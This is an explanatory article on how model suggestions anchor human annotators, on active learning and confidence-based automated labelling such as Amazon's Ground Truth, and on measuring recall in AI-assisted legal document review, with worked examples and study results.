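The suggestions did not save time. On the New York quotations, people took an average of 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's. The comparison is slightly unfair, because people who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were. Still, there is no sign of the halving in time that the Penn Treebank team found. A likely reason is that annotators have to read the whole quotation either way, which takes much of the time.

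People who saw suggestions on the New York quotations felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. But they did no better on test questions the researchers had mixed in to check basic understanding.

Their labels also moved much closer to the model's. Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When people could see GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on the form the suggestions took. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The share of GPT-4's labels that annotators chose unanimously rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

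This made the model look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds wrong labels or leaves out right ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels people had chosen unaided and 0.79 against those they had chosen after seeing its suggestions. When the researchers repeated this with suggestions from Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Only the human labels used for scoring had changed, as in Berzak and colleagues' tests of taggers, where scores rose much less.

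GPT-4's suggestions could also lead a health department to draw quite different conclusions from the conversations about how to persuade people to get vaccinated. Unaided annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to only four quotations, fewer than any other reason for getting vaccinated. With GPT-4's list of suggestions, they applied it to 19, which made it joint second among those reasons.

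The task had no gold labels, so we can't conclude that the labels got worse. The unaided annotators often disagreed with each other, and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been better than their choices. But the two models agreed with each other more (0.62) than either agreed with the unaided annotators. This suggests that both models interpreted some labels in the same way, and differently from most people.

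### Why a majority vote does not help

Having five people label each item is supposed to protect a project from individual mistakes. If each annotator gets 20% of items wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong on only about 6%, because three of the five will rarely be wrong on the same item.

A suggestion that all five annotators see pushes them in the same direction. Suppose each annotator has a 30% chance of applying a certain label to an ambiguous quotation. The chance that at least three of the five apply it is 16%. If seeing the label as a suggestion raises each annotator's chance to 60%, the chance of a majority rises to 68%. With majority voting, a shift of 30 percentage points in individual judgments becomes a shift of 52 points in the final label.

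Adding more voters would make this worse, because once each person is more likely than not to accept a suggestion, a larger group is even more likely to approve it. Agreement between annotators will rise too, as it did in the treebank experiments. A vote can only cancel out the suggestion's influence if some voters have not seen it or have seen a different one.

### A milder result from 2021

Students in an earlier German experiment seemed to handle suggestions better. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Tilman Beck (not Jacob Beck), Lee and colleagues (2021) had 21 students label Twitter posts about measures against the pandemic. The students decided whether each post supported the measures, opposed them, mentioned them neutrally or was unrelated.

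The researchers split the students into three groups of seven. One had no suggestions. Another had suggestions from a model that the researchers had trained on 200 posts labelled by experts. In the third group, the model also learned from each student's own labels during the second half of the work. To measure accuracy, the researchers mixed in 60 of the posts that experts had labelled:

| Suggestions | Students' accuracy | Agreement (kappa) |
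|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 0.48 |
| From a fixed model | 91% | 0.78 |
| From a model that kept learning | 83% | 0.65 |

The students did not become less critical over time. Those with the fixed model accepted 73% of its suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, and the third group's rate was just as stable. Beck and colleagues concluded that students could still judge the suggested label for themselves.

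But the gain in accuracy is much less impressive than it looks, because people were given unusually good suggestions. The test posts came from the model's training data, so the suggestions were right 97% of the time for the fixed model and 94% for the one that kept learning. On posts it had not seen in training, the model was right only about 68% of the time.

Even then, people made the labels worse. The fixed model was wrong on 3% of the test posts, and the students who reviewed its suggestions were wrong on 9%. They must have changed at least 6% of the right suggestions, and more if they corrected any wrong ones. In the third group, the error rate rose from 6% to 17%. The formula predicts this result for a very accurate model.

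The researchers also trained new models on the students' labels. Those trained on labels from students who saw suggestions predicted the experts' labels at least as well as those trained on the unaided group's labels. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the suggestions came from a model trained on the experts' labels.

### Newer experiments, with experts

Crowdworkers and students may care less about the result than professionals do. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested 1,339 Greek teachers on a task they do all the time. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI system. The mark was always wrong. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the right mark, which was either 8 or 2.

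When the suggested mark was too low, teachers' own marks were still off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and 1.6 points if they thought AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too high, the supposed source made no significant difference.

The source of a suggestion may matter less than the suggestion itself. Teachers left roughly half or more of a three-point error uncorrected, even when they had the answer in front of them and thought the suggested mark came from a colleague. But no teacher graded without a suggested mark, so some of the remaining error may reflect how teachers like to grade.

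Programmers have a similar problem with AI agents that write code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python tasks and an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Some faults made the automatic checks fail, but others passed them silently. Participants often missed the silent faults while feeling highly confident.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern is real, it could help explain why three early errors made no difference in the emissions experiment.

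AI suggestions can also help reviewers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88%, and cut review time by 24–34%. The assistant gave citations, which may have made its answers easier to check than labels alone.

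### Changing how people see suggestions

Recent labelling projects have tried several ways to reduce anchoring:

- In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), reviewers can see the model's label but must select one from the full list, so they can't simply click "approve". This makes accepting a label about as much work as changing it.
- *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system for historical documents in which people see two conflicting outputs. They have to choose between them on the evidence, since there is no single suggestion to accept.
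- In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators see the model's labels only after making their own judgment. The model then serves as a second opinion, and it found some cases that people had overlooked.

Jacob Beck and his colleagues suggest having one group decide whether suggestions are right and another supply the corrections. The first group could then reject a label without extra effort. However, their own results support this only weakly, because typing a corrected value did not make people less accurate.

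We have better evidence about asking people to answer first, because the students in Baltay and colleagues' study did so on every X-ray. After seeing the model's answer, they changed only 243 of their 2,550 answers (about one in ten), 184 from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong. So people who commit to an answer first can still benefit from a model's help, but these students ignored much of the good advice along with the bad.

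## Commercial labelling tools: choosing items and labelling the easy ones automatically

With pre-labelling, a person still has to look at every item. Amazon and other companies have sold tools that they say save more by having a model label many items alone. Amazon's tool combines active learning with confidence routing, which means it accepts the model's label if the model's confidence is above a threshold and sends the other items to people.

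### The active learning loop

Suppose a website has 10,000 unlabelled comments and wants a filter that sorts them into "abusive", "spam" and "harmless". Active learning goes like this:

1. People label a small starting set, usually a random one.
2. The developers train a model on the labels they have.
3. The model gives every unlabelled comment a probability for each of the three labels.
4. A formula turns these probabilities into a score, and the comments with the highest scores become the next batch.
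5. People label the batch, and the developers retrain the model on all the labels so far.
6. The team repeats steps 3 to 5 until it decides to stop.

Projects often stop labelling for practical reasons. Of 33 recent projects in Romberg and colleagues' survey, 13 stopped when time or money ran out, and 10 stopped after testing the model against gold labels.

David Lewis and William Gale's 1994 paper *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* is an early source for the method. Lawyers now use a similar loop to find relevant documents.

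The most common way to score the comments is uncertainty sampling, which favours those the model is least sure about. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, measure uncertainty with entropy:

H(x) = − Σⱼ P(yⱼ | x) log₂ P(yⱼ | x)

P(yⱼ | x) is the probability the model gives to label yⱼ for item x, and the sum runs over all the labels. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and highest when all labels are equally likely. Here are three comments with made-up probabilities:

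| Comment | Abusive | Spam | Harmless | Entropy | Gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.07 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.54 | 0.15 |

For comment B, the sum is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.49 × 1.03, or about 1.07. People would label C first and A last. But if a team measured uncertainty by the gap between the two most likely labels, B would come first, because the model gives "abusive" and "harmless" almost equal probabilities. Even a simple version of active learning therefore involves choices that change which data people label.

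The highest-scoring comments may also be nearly identical, such as a hundred copies of one puzzling advert. A simple remedy is to draw the batch at random from a larger group of uncertain items.

A worse problem is that a model can be confident and wrong. If the starting set contains no politely worded threats, the model may give all such threats a 0.98 probability of being harmless. Their entropy is as low as comment A's, so people are unlikely to see them and correct the model. Adding some random comments to each batch, as OpenAI's team did for its content filter, gives people a chance to find such threats.

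### Amazon's automated labelling

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched a labelling service called SageMaker Ground Truth in November 2018, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* (2018). Customers supply images or text and choose who labels them: crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, an outside company or their own staff. They can also switch on automated labelling, which AWS's *Automate data labeling* describes in detail:

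1. The service sends a random sample of the items to people.
2. It divides their labels into a training set and a validation set, and trains a model on the training set.
3. The model labels the validation set and gives each label a confidence score. By comparing these labels with people's, the service finds a threshold above which the model is accurate enough.
4. The model labels the remaining items, and the service keeps the labels that reach the threshold.
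5. The service sends people some of the items with low confidence, retrains the model with their labels and goes through the process again. It stops when every item has a label or when another limit applies, such as the customer's budget for human labels.

For sorting images or texts into categories, Amazon requires automated labels to be at least 95% accurate, and customers can't change this threshold. Accuracy here means agreement with the labels that people would have given, which may themselves be wrong. Amazon requires at least 1,250 items for automated labelling and recommends 5,000 or more, since the model needs a lot of data to become accurate.

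Amazon closed Ground Truth and Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* reports. Existing customers can still use Ground Truth, but AWS plans no new features for it.

The launch post, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, put the possible saving at "up to 70%". Amazon's own demonstration saved much less. In AWS's *Annotate data for less with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, the task was to draw boxes around the birds in 1,000 photographs:

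| Round | Images people labelled | Images the model labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, at random | 0 |
| 2 | 190, at random | 0 |
| 3 | 200, at random | 0 |
| 4 | 200, chosen by the model | 27 |
| 5 | 8, left over | 365 |
| Total | 608 | 392 |

The first 200 images formed the validation set. After the model trained on 200 more, its confidence was high enough to label only 27 images automatically, but after another 200 human labels it could label 365 more. Human labels cost $0.26 per image and automatic ones $0.08, so the total was $189.44, 27% less than the $260 it would have cost to have people label every image.

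At those prices, even a model that labelled every image would have saved only 69%. AWS notes that savings vary between datasets and may be higher for tasks where human labels cost more, such as tracing an object's exact outline.

The number of images also understates how much work people did. Random images had about two boxes each, but the images the model chose had almost 3.5. The whole collection probably contained around 2,000 boxes. People drew about 1,500 of them, or about three-quarters, while labelling 61% of the images. The flat price per image doesn't reflect this difference, which matters to anyone who pays annotators by the hour.

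The automatic boxes were slightly worse than those people drew. AWS scores a box by dividing the area it shares with a reference box by the total area the two cover. The automatic boxes averaged just above the target of 0.6. Two boxes of equal size score 0.6 when one is shifted sideways by a quarter of its width, so a typical automatic box was roughly in the right place but not exact.

### The cost and accuracy of 10,000 labels

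Suppose people label 4,000 of the website's 10,000 comments, including those for training and validation, and the service accepts the model's labels for the other 6,000. People get 2% of their labels wrong, and the model gets 5% of its accepted labels wrong. The prices are the same as in the bird demonstration.

The total cost is 4,000 × $0.26 + 6,000 × $0.08 = $1,520. People make 80 mistakes and the model makes 300, so 380 of the 10,000 labels are wrong and overall accuracy is 96.2%. Here is how that compares with having people label everything, and with two ways that routing can fail:

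| | People's errors | Model's errors | Overall accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People label everything | 200 | – | 98.0% | $2,600 |
| Routing works as planned | 80 | 300 | 96.2% | $1,520 |
| Model is wrong on 10% of accepted labels | 80 | 600 | 93.2% | $1,520 |
| Model is wrong on 20% after the data shift | 80 | 1,200 | 87.2% | $1,520 |

Even when routing works, the website saves 42% but gets nearly twice as many wrong labels, 380 instead of 200. The total may be higher, because people now label the harder comments. If 140 of the 200 mistakes people would have made were on those comments, the total would be 440.

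The model's 5% error rate is also uncertain, even if the service measured it perfectly, because the service compares the model with people who are wrong 2% of the time. The true rate could be anywhere from 3%, if the model was right every time people were wrong, to 7%, if it repeated all of their mistakes. A model that learns from people who judge comments by their swear words will probably be closer to 7%.

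A website's owner might reasonably accept a few hundred extra errors to save $1,080. The two failures are more worrying because the bill stays the same, so the customer has no reason to suspect a problem.

### When confidence scores mislead

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the items it labels with 90% confidence. Neural networks are often overconfident. If a tool accepts every label with at least 95% confidence, an overconfident model could easily be wrong on 10% of them.

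A validation set solves part of this problem. If all the scores are too high but right answers still score higher than wrong ones, the tool can raise its threshold. Calibration therefore matters less than whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If they don't, a higher threshold removes good labels along with bad ones.

Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pearls from Pebbles*, show how bad this can get. They trained a model on 4,000 small photographs in ten categories. It was right on 55% of test images, and they let it label new images with a target of at most 5% errors:

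| Confidence score | Share of images labelled | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ordinary scores | 2.9% | 10% |
| The same scores after standard recalibration | 4.9% | 14% |
| Scores from the researchers' method, Colander | 50% | 3.4% |

Colander trains a small second network to score the first one's answers, aiming to accept as many labels as possible while keeping errors within the target. The first network gave the same answers in all three cases, so it could already label half the images accurately, but its own scores didn't show which half. The researchers chose this single example to introduce their method, and other models' own scores may be more useful.

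A model that is wrong almost half the time can still label some items reliably. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an artificial dataset of two rings of points, one inside the other. The model has to separate the rings with a straight line, and even the best line is wrong on half the points. But a line can cut off a slice of the outer ring that contains no points from the inner one. The tool labels that slice, removes it and trains a new model on what is left. By repeating this, it labelled almost all the points with an error rate below 1%.

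The procedure in this study follows commercial tools such as Ground Truth, whose owners publish little about how well they work. The researchers also tried it on real data. One task was to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and the other was to sort images from a collection called Tiny-ImageNet into 200 categories. In some runs they added a safety margin, which makes the tool allow for chance when it estimates the error rate:

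| Task | Validation labels | Safety margin | Target error | Actual error | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 200 | No | 5% | 4.8% | 83% |
| Film reviews | 1,000 | Yes | 5% | 1.6% | 70% |
| Images | 10,000 | No | 10% | 13.4% | 44% |
| Images | 10,000 | Yes | 10% | 9.0% | 32% |

The tool clearly succeeded on the film reviews. With at most 500 human labels for training and 200 for validation, it labelled about 16,600 of the 20,000 reviews and stayed within its target.

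The images needed far more human work. With 2,000 validation labels, the tool could not label any images. With 10,000 validation labels and up to 10,000 training labels, it met its target only when it used the safety margin, and then it labelled less than a third of the images. A customer with a hard task might pay for thousands of human labels before learning that the tool can automate only a small part of the work.

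Validation takes so many labels because error estimates from small samples are imprecise. If the model gets 5 out of 100 validation items wrong, its true error rate could easily be from 2% to 11%. Halving that uncertainty takes about four times as many labels. The tool also tries many thresholds and picks the lowest one that seems to meet the target, so its choice tends to look good partly by luck.

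### When the data change

All these estimates assume that the validation items resemble the items the model will label. AWS states this assumption in its description of the bird demonstration. The assumption is reasonable when the validation set is a random sample of the same collection, but it fails if the customer later uses the model and threshold on different data.

Suppose the website adds a forum for video games, where people write "I'll kill you next round" to their friends. The old model is confident that these comments are abusive, so the tool accepts its labels. If the model is now wrong on 20% of the labels it is confident about, overall accuracy falls to 87.2%, as in the last row of the table of costs. The confidence scores may look the same as before, so to find the problem somebody has to label a fresh random sample from the new forum, including comments where the model is confident.

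Routing can also cause a shift, because the tool removes easy items from the pool in the first round, while similar items may remain in the validation set. Suppose 100 validation items score above the new threshold. Eighty are easy ones like those the tool has already labelled, and the model gets two of them wrong. The other 20 resemble what is left in the pool, and the model gets three of them wrong. The overall error rate is 5%, but it is 15% on the kind of item the tool is about to label.

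Vishwakarma and colleagues' procedure avoids this by removing the easy items from the validation set as well. But this makes the validation set smaller each round, so the estimates become less precise as the items become harder.

Confidence routing can be used without active learning. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind later used it to decide which judgments of chatbot answers to leave to a model. The same two questions apply there: whether the confidence scores separate the model's right judgments from its wrong ones, and whether the validation items resemble the rest.

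### Data chosen for one model

Active learning has a different weakness, in that the data one model chooses may not suit other models. A dataset often stays in use for many years, long after the model that helped build it is out of date. Lowell and colleagues tested whether the data one model chose would also help another.

They simulated active learning on datasets that already had labels. They hid the labels, gave each model a random 2.5% of them to start with, and revealed more as the model selected items. For sorting texts into categories, they used four datasets, three kinds of model and three ways of choosing items. They compared each result with the same model's accuracy when trained on the same number of randomly chosen items, and averaged every result over ten runs.

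Active learning beat random choice in 60.9% of the comparisons. At least one method of choosing items beat random choice in 75% of the cases, but the best method varied, and a team has to pick one in advance. When data chosen for one model was used to train another, the second model did better than with randomly chosen data in only 37.5% of the comparisons.

Here is the accuracy of one of the models, a neural network called an LSTM, after training on 20% of the available texts. The other two models, an SVM and a CNN, also chose data for it:

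| Task | Random data | Chosen by LSTM | Chosen by SVM | Chosen by CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 67.2% | 67.0% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Subjective or objective | 86.7% | 87.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Types of question | 71.5% | 73.3% | 72.7% | 71.0% |
| Customer reviews | 68.0% | 66.3% | 66.6% | 66.5% |

The LSTM did better with data it had selected itself than with random data on two of the four tasks. With data selected by another model, it did worse in seven cases out of eight, probably because each model selects data that targets its own weaknesses, and a new model has different ones.

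Training on items selected by other models hurt the LSTM more than the SVM and the CNN, and most of the differences are only a point or two. Active learning also did consistently better in a second task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in text, and its benefits there carried over when a different model was trained on the data. Lowell and colleagues' results therefore show that the benefits of active learning are usually small and hard to predict, not that it fails in general.

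A team also can't easily find out whether active learning is working. It would need to label a random sample of similar size for comparison, which means doing the extra labelling it hoped to avoid. Even if active learning helps early on, it may not help later.

Ground Truth avoids part of this problem because every item can get a label, so a later model can learn from the whole collection. But if 6,000 of the 10,000 labels come from the first model, the later model will learn the first one's mistakes too.

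Later results are mixed. Romberg and colleagues credit studies from 2022 and 2023 with progress on making the chosen data useful for other models. They also cite several studies in which uncertainty sampling performed well with newer language models. In one of their own studies, from 2022, such models could halve the manual work of active learning. But they also cite Ghose and Nguyen, who warned in 2024 that active learning for text can still do worse than choosing items at random.

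### How many people use active learning

The survey by Romberg and colleagues gives some idea of how active learning works outside simulations. Of its 144 respondents, 63 had used the method, and 48 of those had used it with human annotators. The researchers looked most closely at 33 of these respondents' projects, which had started in 2020 or later.

Respondents considered 30 of the 33 projects successful, but said active learning was effective in only 22. Twenty-eight respondents would use it again without reservations. These are impressions, and probably few teams labelled a random sample for comparison. None of the projects used Amazon's Ground Truth, but the survey covered only work with language, and much of Ground Truth is for images.

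The 63 users most often mentioned these obstacles:

- items that are hard to label, for example because they are ambiguous (59%)
- working with several annotators, which includes dividing up the work and settling disagreements (56%)
- choosing a model and a method of selecting items (49%).

The first obstacle results partly from the method, because uncertainty sampling selects items the model is uncertain about, and many of them will also be hard for people. Annotators may need more time for each item and disagree more often, so a project that halves the number of labels won't necessarily halve the cost.

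Fifty-seven people had used other methods to cope with a shortage of labels but had not used active learning. Of these, 28 said they lacked the expertise for it, 21 did not want the work of setting it up, and 18 knew of no suitable tool. Fourteen doubted that it would reduce costs, and 12 could not estimate the savings in advance.

*A Web Survey on the Use of Active Learning* (Tomanek and Olsson, 2009) found that 11 of 54 respondents (20%) had used active learning in their labelling projects. The fairest comparison from Romberg and colleagues' survey is 33%, the share of all 144 respondents who had used active learning with human annotators. The share who had used it at all was 44%. Their headline figure of 53% overstates the increase since 2009 because it leaves out respondents who had never used any computational method to deal with a lack of labels.

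Even 33% is probably too high for the field as a whole. The researchers sent personal emails to 601 people who had co-written papers on active learning, and who were therefore much more likely than others to have used it. Among the 111 respondents recruited in other ways, 36 (32%) had used active learning, counting those who had only run simulations. Tomanek and Olsson thought that users were over-represented in their survey too. Use has probably grown since 2009, but the two surveys don't show by how much.

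The obstacles to active learning have changed less than the technology. People in 2009 already doubted the savings and complained about the work of building suitable software. Some wanted a dataset for many purposes, such as calculating statistics about language, and avoided active learning because letting a model choose the items would have made the dataset unrepresentative. The old complaint that annotators had to wait while the model retrained has faded. About half of the users in the new survey would accept a wait of ten hours or more between rounds.

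## Document review in lawsuits: measuring what the machine misses

Lawyers in large lawsuits also use active learning, but they want the documents it finds rather than the model it trains. Before an American trial, each side can ask the other for every document on a given subject, such as emails about shredding records. The recipient has to search its files and hand over what it finds, including documents that damage its case.

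Relevant documents are usually rare. They made up between 0.25% and 3.9% of the collections that Cormack and Grossman studied in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014). If one document in a hundred is relevant, a company with a million documents has 10,000 to find. According to *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, by O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, one person reading 300 documents a day would need nine years without a day off to read all million.

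The party requesting documents has reason to distrust the search, because its opponent chooses the software, judges the documents and decides when to stop, and might benefit if the most damaging ones were never found. American court rules treat an incomplete response as a failure to respond, but they also protect companies from costs out of proportion to the case. The two sides argue about recall, the share of relevant documents found, because relevant documents are so rare that a search can miss most of them and still have high accuracy.

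People are also bad at guessing their own recall. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) recounts a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which skilled paralegals ran keyword searches until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. Their precision, the share of retrieved documents that were relevant, was 79%, so the results probably looked fine to them.

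### How continuous active learning works

Continuous active learning is probably the most widely used method for large reviews, according to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of specialists in electronic evidence. It is a variation on the active learning loop:

1. A lawyer runs a keyword search, and reviewers label some of the results as relevant or not, which gives the model its starting set.
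2. Reviewers label the unread documents that the model considers most likely to be relevant, and the model retrains.
3. The team repeats step 2 until new batches contain so few relevant documents that reading more isn't worth the cost.

A later version, which Cormack and Grossman (2015) describe in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, can start from a short query or a single relevant document.

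The documents ranked most likely to be relevant may teach the model less than the ones uncertainty sampling would choose. But reviewers have to find the relevant documents anyway, so little of their reading is wasted. Once they have read the obvious ones, harder ones move to the top of the list, and the model learns from those.

With uncertainty sampling, the team trains a model, stops training, and then reviews the documents that the model ranks highest. Some companies instead trained their models on randomly chosen documents. With both approaches, somebody has to decide when the model is good enough, which is hard to judge. In continuous active learning, training continues throughout the review, so the team only has to decide when to stop reviewing.

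Supporters of training on randomly chosen documents argued that hand-picked examples would bias the model against whole types of document. Cormack and Grossman replied that random samples have this problem too. In their example, a collection holds a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each are relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents will include about 100 spreadsheets, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that none of them is relevant. The model may then learn to treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant.

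### Eight simulated reviews

Cormack and Grossman tested the three methods on eight tasks, each with about 290,000 to 1.1 million documents. Four tasks used emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and mock requests from TREC, a series of search competitions run by an American government institute. The other four came from real legal matters.

The researchers simulated the reviewer by supplying labels from an earlier human review, mistakes included, whenever a method needed them. Depending on the task, the human reviewers had found between 84% and 100% of the relevant documents, and between 31% and 100% of the documents they labelled relevant were actually relevant. Each method worked in batches of 1,000. The researchers used separate gold labels to count how many documents a person would have to read, including those for training, to find 75% of the relevant ones.

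Here are the results in thousands of documents. "Best" means that training stopped at the ideal moment, which the researchers could identify only in hindsight:

| Task | Share relevant | Continuous | Uncertainty, stopped at 2,000 | Uncertainty, best | Random, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 0.34% | 6 | 237 | 7 | 56 |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 1.31% | 11 | 34 | 12 | 26 |
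| Financial forecasts | 0.25% | 6 | 43 | 6 | 99 |
| Fantasy football | 1.22% | 11 | 55 | 13 | 35 |
| Regulator's request A | 0.36% | 11 | 210 | 12 | 85 |
| Regulator's request B | 1.52% | 8 | 119 | 10 | 20 |
| Subpoena C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Regulator's request D | 3.92% | 18 | 60 | 18 | 37 |

Across all eight tasks, continuous active learning needed 75,000 documents and random training needed 365,000, nearly five times as many. Uncertainty sampling needed only 83,000 if training stopped at the ideal point, but a team in a real case would have to guess when that was. For the prepaid deals, stopping after 2,000 training documents meant reading 237,000 in total, while stopping after 5,000 would have meant reading only 7,000.

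The starting documents can matter a great deal. When the researchers replaced the keyword search with 1,000 random documents, most results hardly changed. But for the financial forecasts, only two of the 1,000 were relevant, which was too few for the model to learn from. Continuous active learning then required review of 637,000 of the collection's 723,537 documents.

The random-training result is convincing because the gap is large and appears in every task. The absolute numbers are less reliable. In the four real matters, the gold labels came from what the original review had handed over, so any relevant document it missed counted as irrelevant. A relevant document also counted as found once it came up for review, even if the reviewer would have rejected it. The figures therefore measure how well the model finds documents but leave out some of the errors reviewers can make when judging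 them.

### Against people who read everything

Many lawyers assumed that the safest method was to have a person read every document. Grossman and Cormack tested this with data from the 2009 TREC competition, which used 836,165 Enron emails and attachments. They compared the results of two teams that used software against those of law students and professional reviewers who labelled documents without it.

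| Request | Recall, people | Recall, assisted | Precision, people | Precision, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 75.6% | 77.8% | 5.0% | 91.2% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 79.9% | 67.3% | 26.7% | 88.4% |
| Financial forecasts | 25.2% | 86.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 36.9% | 76.2% | 25.5% | 84.4% |
| Fantasy football | 79.0% | 76.1% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
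| Average | 59.3% | 76.7% | 31.7% | 84.7% |

A judge later summarized the recall figures as 25% to 80% for people and 67% to 86% for assisted review. The assisted teams read only 1.9% of the collection on average.

The result for precision is strong, but the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. Assisted review had clearly higher recall on two requests and did not differ significantly on the other three. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the competition's eleven teams because those two seemed most likely to beat human reviewers, and Cormack had worked on one of them. They allowed for this choice in their statistics, but the study still shows what good assisted review can do rather than what a typical company will get.

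The human reviewers also read only part of the collection. They labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents per request, and the researchers estimated how they would have done on the rest. A senior lawyer settled disputed labels, and the teams could ask that lawyer beforehand what counted as relevant. The reviewers had the lawyer's written guidelines, which Grossman and Cormack consider more detailed than what the teams had.

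Grossman and Cormack examined whether reviewers missed documents by mistake or because relevance is debatable. They looked at 211 documents that professional reviewers had rejected but an assisted team and the senior lawyer considered relevant. They judged 65% of the rejections to be plain mistakes, including that of an email whose writer would "be shredding" until 11am. In another 31%, they thought the reviewer had misread the guidelines, and they considered only 4% debatable. The two researchers made these judgments themselves, but the examples they print are convincing.

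If people miss this much, reading everything does not prove a search was complete. In 2012 an American judge wrote that the FBI would have been wise to run verification tests on its manual reviews, as Grossman and Cormack record in *Selected Court Citations*.

### Sampling the discards

The usual test is to take a random sample of the documents that nobody reviewed and see how many are relevant. Lawyers call it an elusion test, since it looks for documents that eluded the search. If a review finds *F* relevant documents and leaves *D* unread, and a sample of *n* unread documents contains *k* relevant ones, then:

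estimated recall = F / (F + D × k/n)

Suppose a company finds 9,000 relevant documents and discards 500,000 unread. It samples 2,000 of the discards and finds that four are relevant. That is 0.2%, which implies about 1,000 relevant documents among the discards. Estimated recall is 9,000 / (9,000 + 1,000), or 90%.

Four is a small number, so the estimate is rough. A 95% confidence interval for the missed documents runs from about 270 to 2,560, which puts recall between 78% and 97%. The other side might reasonably accept a search that found 97% but object to one that found 78%.

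Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labelling the documents a model selected, however many, cannot show how much it missed. Somebody has to sample the discards. To be 95% confident that the company missed fewer than 1,000 relevant documents, reviewers would have to read about 1,500 discards and find nothing relevant. To lower that limit to 100, they would have to read about 15,000.

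The calculation also assumes that the people who read the sample make no mistakes. If they overlook half of the relevant documents, then the sample really contained eight, the company missed about 2,000, and recall is 82%. Mistakes in the other direction matter just as much because relevant documents are so rare. A reviewer who wrongly accepts one irrelevant document in 500 would find four "relevant" ones in a sample that contains none. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but does not correct these mistakes.

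Sampling the discards also misses the reviewers' mistakes, because the discards contain only documents nobody read. Suppose the reviewers read 20,000 documents, accepted 9,000 and rejected 11,000. A second reviewer checks samples of both groups and considers 90% of the accepted documents and 20% of the rejected ones relevant. The company has found 8,100 relevant documents, rejected 2,200 by mistake and left another 1,000 relevant ones unread. Recall is 8,100 / 11,300, or 72%, but the estimate from the discard sample is still 90%.

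O'Halloran and colleagues measured this gap in a billion-dollar Irish lawsuit over a failed insurance company. Barristers reviewed 169,000 documents with a leading company's software, and then read a sample of the discards. An independent reviewer labelled the same sample, and also a sample from every group, including documents that the barristers had accepted or rejected. The independent reviewer didn't know the earlier decisions. These are the resulting estimates of recall for the six requests with complete figures:

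| Request | Discards, original reviewers | Same discards, independent reviewer | All groups, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

If the last column is right, the original reviewers' check overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points on five of the six requests and understated it by 14 points on request 4. For request 9, the estimate fell from 91% to 40% when a different person read the same sample. The original reviewers knew that the discards were not supposed to contain anything relevant, which may have influenced them. But the last column rests on one person's judgment, and another reviewer might have produced different figures.

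The software in the table performed worse than Cormack and Grossman's continuous active learning tool on all six requests. In the worst case, its recall was 24%, compared with 78% for their tool. It filled 30% of each batch with uncertain and random documents, and O'Halloran and colleagues think this held it back. The two tools also used different algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show whether random documents are worth including. Cormack and Grossman are two of the study's five authors.

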